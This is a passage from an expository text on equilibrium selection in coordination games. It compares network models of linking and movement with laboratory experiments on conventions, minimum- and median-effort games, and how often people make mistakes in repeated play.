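People end up at A with free links but at B with free movement. The outcomes differ because Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players, who choose their links, care about their total payoff, while Ely's players, who choose where to move, care about their average payoff per partner.

Suppose a player can join one B-player or stay with 98 A-players. Joining the B-player raises her average payoff from 3 to 4 but lowers her total from 294 to 4. She leaves if she cares about the average, and the population moves to B, but if she cares about the total, she stays until there are enough B-players to make up for the partners she would lose. Ely also considered total payoffs and found that the population can then end up at A.

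The right measure depends on what limits people's dealings with each other. Someone who can fill a fixed number of hours with any partner will care about the average, while a trader who can serve every customer at once will care about the total.

Weidenholzer describes work with Mathias Staudigl on players who care about their total payoff but can have only a few links, just as most people can keep up only a limited number of relationships. Suppose each player in a population of 101 can form four free links and earns only from the links she forms herself. When everyone plays A, she earns 12. If four others switch to B by mistake, she can link to them, play B and earn 16. When everyone plays B, she already earns 16 and can't earn more than 12 by playing A. She has no reason to switch as long as at least four of the other 100 players still play B.

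With few links, four mistakes can lead to B, but almost everyone has to make a mistake to overturn B. If each player can instead link to everyone without lowering their payoff, matching is uniform again and A wins. Staudigl and Weidenholzer find that A wins only if people can have many links and each link lowers their payoff only slightly.

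## What do people do when they play these games in the laboratory?

In a typical laboratory experiment on coordination, students sit at separate computers and play the same game for a fixed number of rounds. They can't talk, and they earn money according to the game's payoffs. The experimenters decide who plays whom and record every choice. This lets them see which convention a group reaches and whether people follow the rules that the theories assume.

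### Groups of three and circles of eight

Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, compared play in small fixed groups with play around a circle. Their game is close to the running example. If both players choose A, each gets 80 points, and if both choose B, each gets 90. If they choose differently, the A-player gets 60 and the B-player gets 10. B is payoff-dominant and A is risk-dominant, with a threshold of 3/10.

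Each subject had two opponents, made the same choice against both, and received the lower of the two payoffs. Of the 88 subjects, 24 were in eight groups of three, in which everyone played the other two. The other 64 were in eight circles of eight, in which everyone played their two neighbors. The game lasted 20 rounds.

The fixed groups quickly coordinated on B, while the circles drifted towards A. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000) report that seven of the eight fixed groups reached all-B within a few rounds. On the circles, 47 per cent of people chose A in the first round, and A made up 75 per cent of choices over all 20 rounds. Every circle reached all-A at some point. Berninghaus and colleagues write in their introduction that eight circles ended at all-A, but they report four in their detailed results.

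The circles behaved roughly as Ellison's model predicts, since A can spread round a circle from a few players. But the groups should have gone to A as well. In a group of three, one A-player makes up half of each other person's opponents, which is well above the threshold. If everyone played a best response to the previous round, a group with a single A-player would all be playing A two rounds later. Seven of the 24 people in the groups began with A, so at least three groups contained an A-player, but at least two of those groups reached all-B.

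They could do so because people in groups often didn't play the best response. When one opponent had just played A and the other B, the best response was A, but people in groups chose it only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent on the circles. One possible reason is that it is more worthwhile to keep playing B in a small group. A player there has only two people to win over, and they respond only to her and to each other. On a circle, each of her neighbours also responds to someone she doesn't play against.

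### The same best responses, but different play

Berninghaus and colleagues repeated the comparison with one change, paying people the average of their two payoffs instead of the lower one.

| Opponents' choices | A earns (lower payoff) | B earns (lower payoff) | A earns (average) | B earns (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| One A, one B | 60 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Both B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

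The best responses are the same under both payment rules, because A is better whenever at least one opponent plays it. A model in which people play best responses and all mistakes are equally likely therefore predicts the same play under both. The next table shows the results, including those from two further treatments in which each person had four neighbours. There were eight populations of each kind and 432 people in all. Some populations reached both conventions and some reached neither.

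| Who meets whom | Payoff | A in round 1 | A over 20 rounds | Populations that reached all-A | Populations that reached all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 3 | Lower | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Circle of 8, 2 neighbours | Lower | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 |
| Groups of 3 | Average | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| Circle of 8, 2 neighbours | Average | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| Circle of 16, 4 neighbours | Average | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
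| Lattice of 16, 4 neighbours | Average | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

When people received the average payoff instead of the lower one, most circles of eight came to play B, and the difference between circles and groups was no longer statistically significant. The payment rule changes how much people lose by playing B when one neighbour plays A and the other plays B. The loss is 50 points if they receive the lower payoff and 20 if they receive the average. On the circles, people in this position chose A 64 per cent of the time when the loss was 50 points and 47 per cent when it was 20.

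We would expect this from the logit response. Berninghaus and colleagues also cite an experiment by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck in which groups were more likely to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium when best responses brought a larger gain. But the size of this gain can't be the whole explanation, because people in the groups of three chose A about equally often under both payment rules.

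### Neighbours and lattices

In Ellison's model, where players are arranged in a circle, one player choosing A can move everyone else from B to A if each player has two neighbours, but it takes two such players if each has four. In the laboratory, people with four neighbours chose A more often in the first round than people with two, but the difference disappeared after a few rounds.

The circles of 16 fit the model worst. Nearly half the people on them began with A, and if everyone had played best responses, A would usually have spread round the whole circle within a few rounds. But only one of the eight populations reached all-A, at the very end, and four reached all-B.

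On the lattice, as in the running game, blocks of A-players should stop growing at their edges, so mixtures of A and B can be stable. Yet people played A much more on the lattice than on the circle, and no population settled into a stable mixture. Everyone received the same instructions and knew that they had four neighbours who also had other neighbours, but they did not know how the network was arranged.

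Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that the lattice made people's choices less stable. Subjects changed their choice in 14 per cent of rounds on the lattice and 11 per cent on the circle, and those who had seen more changes among their neighbours were more likely to play A, the safer choice. Simulated players who followed the same rule on both networks also changed more often on the lattice. The explanation is plausible, but there were only eight populations on each network, so the difference between the networks could also be due to chance.

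In other experiments, too, the network mattered less than in the theory, or in a different way. Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, found that inexperienced groups reached a convention by adapting, and that the network's structure did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant one. Experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant convention regardless of its risk.

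In a more recent experiment, *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave people with the same goal noisy information about which action would achieve it. People could share this information only locally. Agreement on the correct action was less common in larger networks with fewer local connections, where small groups held on to wrong beliefs. So different choices can persist in the same network, but the cause here was poor information rather than the threshold of a coordination game.

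### Seven levels of effort

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran some of the best-known experiments on coordination around 1990. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes and analyses them. In one game, 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group. In dollars, each person earned

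0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, they earn $1.30 each, and if everyone chooses 1, they earn $0.70 each. Someone who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort that everyone shares is a strict equilibrium, because extra effort is wasted and working less loses more in output than it saves in effort.

In the first round, 31 per cent of people chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. Even so, the large groups moved towards 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. When people played the same game in pairs, with a new partner each round, their efforts changed slowly and showed little or no trend.

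A simpler version with two effort levels shows why group size matters. Suppose high effort pays 2 if everyone else chooses it and nothing otherwise, while low effort always pays 1. With one partner, high effort has the higher expected payoff if you are more than 50 per cent sure that she will choose it. With 14 others who decide independently, you have to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of them.

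In another set of games, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one person couldn't spoil the outcome. Effort no longer drifted downwards. All 12 groups settled on the median of their own first round, which differed between groups and was usually inefficient.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil then let 18 people bid in each round for nine places in one of the median games. All six groups that had played this game without an auction had settled on inefficient efforts. In all eight groups with an auction, the players bid the price up to a level that they could recover only if everyone chose 7, and they were all choosing 7 within three to five rounds. Anyone who paid this price presumably expected high effort, and the others could infer this without talking. Crawford and Bruno Broseta estimate that about half of the improvement came from such inferences, and most of the rest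 from the auction selecting the more optimistic bidders.

### How a group locks in

Crawford explains these results with a model in which each person moves part of the way towards the last announced result:

next effort = β × (announced result) + (1−β) × (own last effort) + random shock.

For the large groups, Crawford estimated β at 0.25. Without the shock, someone who chose 7 and then learned that the lowest effort was 3 would move to 6. The shocks represent differences in how people interpret what they have seen, and they shrink as people learn to predict each other.

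Without shocks, nobody would go below the announced minimum, so it would stay where it was in the first round. Shocks occasionally push someone below it, and everyone then moves towards the new, lower minimum. An upward shock has no such effect, because one person's extra effort doesn't raise the minimum. When payoffs depend on the median, upward and downward shocks tend to cancel. In the large-group experiments, the minimum fell in nine of the 13 rounds in which it could have fallen.

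The model also gives the size of the drift. The average final effort is roughly

α₀ + βμS,

where α₀ is the average initial effort, S is the total spread of people's beliefs over all rounds, and μ depends on which effort counts. For the median, μ is zero, so play stays near where it began. For the lowest of 15 people it is −1.74. Crawford estimated α₀ at 5.45 for the large groups and thought S very unlikely to be below 10. The predicted final effort is then at most 5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10, or 1.10.

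If the shocks die away fast enough, the group settles permanently on one equilibrium. Which one it reaches depends on early play, the size of the group, and chance. Crawford contrasts this with the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young, in which the mistake rate is constant over time and the theorist then takes the limit as that rate goes to zero. In these games, those models select the lowest effort if the payoff depends on any effort below the median, and leave every equilibrium possible if it depends on the median itself. These predictions match the broad pattern of the results, but they don't explain how group size matters, or why a particular group in a median game ends up at 4 rather than 6.

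The experiments also reached equilibrium differently from models that rely on rare mistakes. In the large groups, effort fell because people were still uncertain about what the others would do, not because several of them made mistakes at once. Once everyone had reached effort 1, the minimum could rise only if they all increased their effort in the same round.

In Crawford's estimated model, however, the first round's median accounts for only 46 to 81 per cent of the variation in where median groups end up, depending on the payoffs. All 12 real groups stayed at their first median, which probably made early play look slightly more powerful than it is.

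### How often people follow the rule

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, measured mistakes directly and found that 96 per cent of subjects' choices were best responses to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, used the same experiments, with 260 subjects, to test whether the remaining 4 per cent affected the outcome.

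Twenty people sat on a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, and chose red or blue for 150 rounds. They earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Every second person also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the others earned the same bonus for choosing blue. If the bonus is 1 and everyone chooses their favourite colour, each person earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching, so nobody would change except by mistake.

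But suppose the two blue-lovers on either side of a red-lover choose red by mistake. The next blue-lover in each direction now has three red neighbours, so she earns more from red and switches. Red can then spread round the whole circle. With a bonus of 3, she would stay with blue, and the mistakes would die out.

Six groups of 20 played on this network, and the results matched these predictions. All three groups with the small bonus soon settled on one colour, while all three with the large bonus kept both colours for 150 rounds. This is good evidence for the mechanism in Ellison's model. The experiment doesn't test whether the risk-dominant convention wins, because red and blue were equally risky and equally good for the group as a whole.

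The mistakes that mattered were not particularly rare either. Mäs and Helbing fitted a logit response to the data, and their estimate implies that people make a mistake about 18 per cent of the time when it loses them one unit, 1 per cent when it loses them three and 0.06 per cent when it loses them five. A mistake loses only one unit when everyone plays their own favourite colour and the bonus is small, so three or four of the 20 people should make one in each round. After they have all settled on one colour, a mistake loses three or five units, and mistakes become much rarer.

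Best response describes people's choices less well when their neighbours are evenly divided. On Berninghaus and colleagues' circles of eight with average payoffs, people with one neighbour choosing A and one choosing B chose A 40 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 per cent in the last ten. They may have been trying to establish B while there was still time to benefit from it, or they may have begun with optimistic beliefs and slowly given them up.

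Their own previous choice mattered even more. In the same position, people who had just played A played it again 82 per cent of the time, while those who had just played B switched to A only 20 per cent of the time. This could be the inertia that many of the models assume, or some people may like A more than others do.

### Who makes mistakes, and when

*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) found a similar rate of best responses but a different pattern of mistakes. Lim and Neary ran 12 sessions of 200 rounds, with 20 people in each session. Everyone played everyone else, and after each round learned how many people had made each choice. A larger group preferred one choice and a smaller group preferred the other, but a mismatch paid nothing. In one version, the 11 members of the larger group could earn up to 57 points by matching on their favourite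 choice and up to 43 by matching on the other. The nine members of the smaller group could earn up to 67 on their favourite and up to 33 on the other.

Just over 92 per cent of choices were best responses. The other choices were far from random:

- **They favoured people's own side.** When the larger group's favourite was the best response in this version, its members deviated 2 per cent of the time and members of the smaller group 21 per cent.
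- **They came in runs.** In the same version, someone who had just deviated did so again 53 per cent of the time. After a best response, the figure was 3 per cent.
- **They became less common.** People deviated less and less often as the session went on.

In surveys after the experiment, some subjects said they had deviated to show they were unhappy with how the group was playing. These subjects are closer to the teacher who plays B to win over her partner than to someone who presses the wrong key.

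Mäs and Nax found that people made mistakes less often when a mistake would lose them more, as the logit response assumes. Lim and Neary found that people deviated less when the best response paid more, but that the payoff from deviating made no difference. Lim and Neary's result is less secure, because the effect of the best response's payoff is clear in the pooled data but statistically significant in only four of the 12 sessions. The two payoffs are also hard to separate, because both depend on how many others make each choice, and one rises when the other falls.

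The experiments also gave people different information. Lim and Neary's subjects knew what both groups earned, so they knew whom they might persuade. Mäs and Nax's subjects did not know their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network, and there was little sign that their mistakes came in runs. So Bergin and Lipman were right to doubt that mistake rates are constant, but how the rates vary seems to depend on what people know about each other.

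The mistake rate in a given game may also depend on which other games people have seen. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that subjects coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in play to cognitive noise, meaning imprecision in how people process the payoffs.

### When the rule would go on failing

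Mäs and Helbing's second network linked each person only to people who preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their favourite colour, nobody matches their neighbours. If everyone then plays a best response, they all switch at once and still don't match, like the alternating players on the circle without inertia. With a small bonus, the switching should continue for all 150 rounds, even with random mistakes.

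Real people soon stopped alternating. All three groups with the small bonus quickly settled on one colour, and the four groups with the large bonus also alternated only briefly. Fudenberg and Kreps had objected that people would notice such a pattern in the battle of the sexes, and these subjects evidently did. A rule that describes 96 per cent of choices can still wrongly predict what a group will do if people abandon the rule exactly when it keeps failing.

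### Two hundred rounds and the long run

Lim and Neary's groups stuck to one equilibrium less firmly than Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's. In every session they left at least one strict equilibrium, and they crossed between the basins of attraction of different equilibria five to 27 times. We can therefore compare where they eventually settled with the long-run predictions of three accounts of mistakes. In one of these, the directed account, people deviate only towards their own favourite.

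| Sizes of the two groups | Equal mistakes | Logit response | Directed mistakes | Where play settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite |
| 12 and 8 | Larger group's favourite | Larger group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Larger group's favourite |
| 15 and 5 | Larger group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Larger group's favourite |

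The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely predicts all three outcomes, although the individual choices clearly show that some mistakes were more likely than others. A simpler explanation is where play started. If each group begins with its own favourite, as people nearly did in the first version, then in the other two versions it takes only one or two deviations to reach the larger group's favourite, but at least four to reach the smaller group's. The outcomes of a 200-round session can easily reflect this difference instead of the long-run prediction.

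The number of deviations falls, but two hundred rounds are too few to show whether the mistake rate levels off or keeps falling towards zero. Whether a population eventually locks in depends on which of these happens. Crawford remarks that "no amount of real data can refute a long-run prediction".

Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in an earlier experiment that groups were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they had more rounds to play. People who expect many rounds have more reason to hold out for B, so a longer session changes how they play from the beginning.

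Ellison's comparison of speeds is easier to test. Suppose 20 people played the running game, all started at B, and made mistakes one time in ten. Under uniform matching, the group would move to A only if at least eight people played A at once, which would happen by mistake about once in 2,400 rounds. On a circle with two neighbours each, a single mistake could be enough. If Ellison is right, in a 200-round session the group should almost always move to A on the circle and usually stay at B under uniform matching. Groups of three are too small for this test, because one mistake can move them to A even under uniform matching. Even if 20 people behaved as predicted, the test would not show that the uniformly matched group would eventually move to A.
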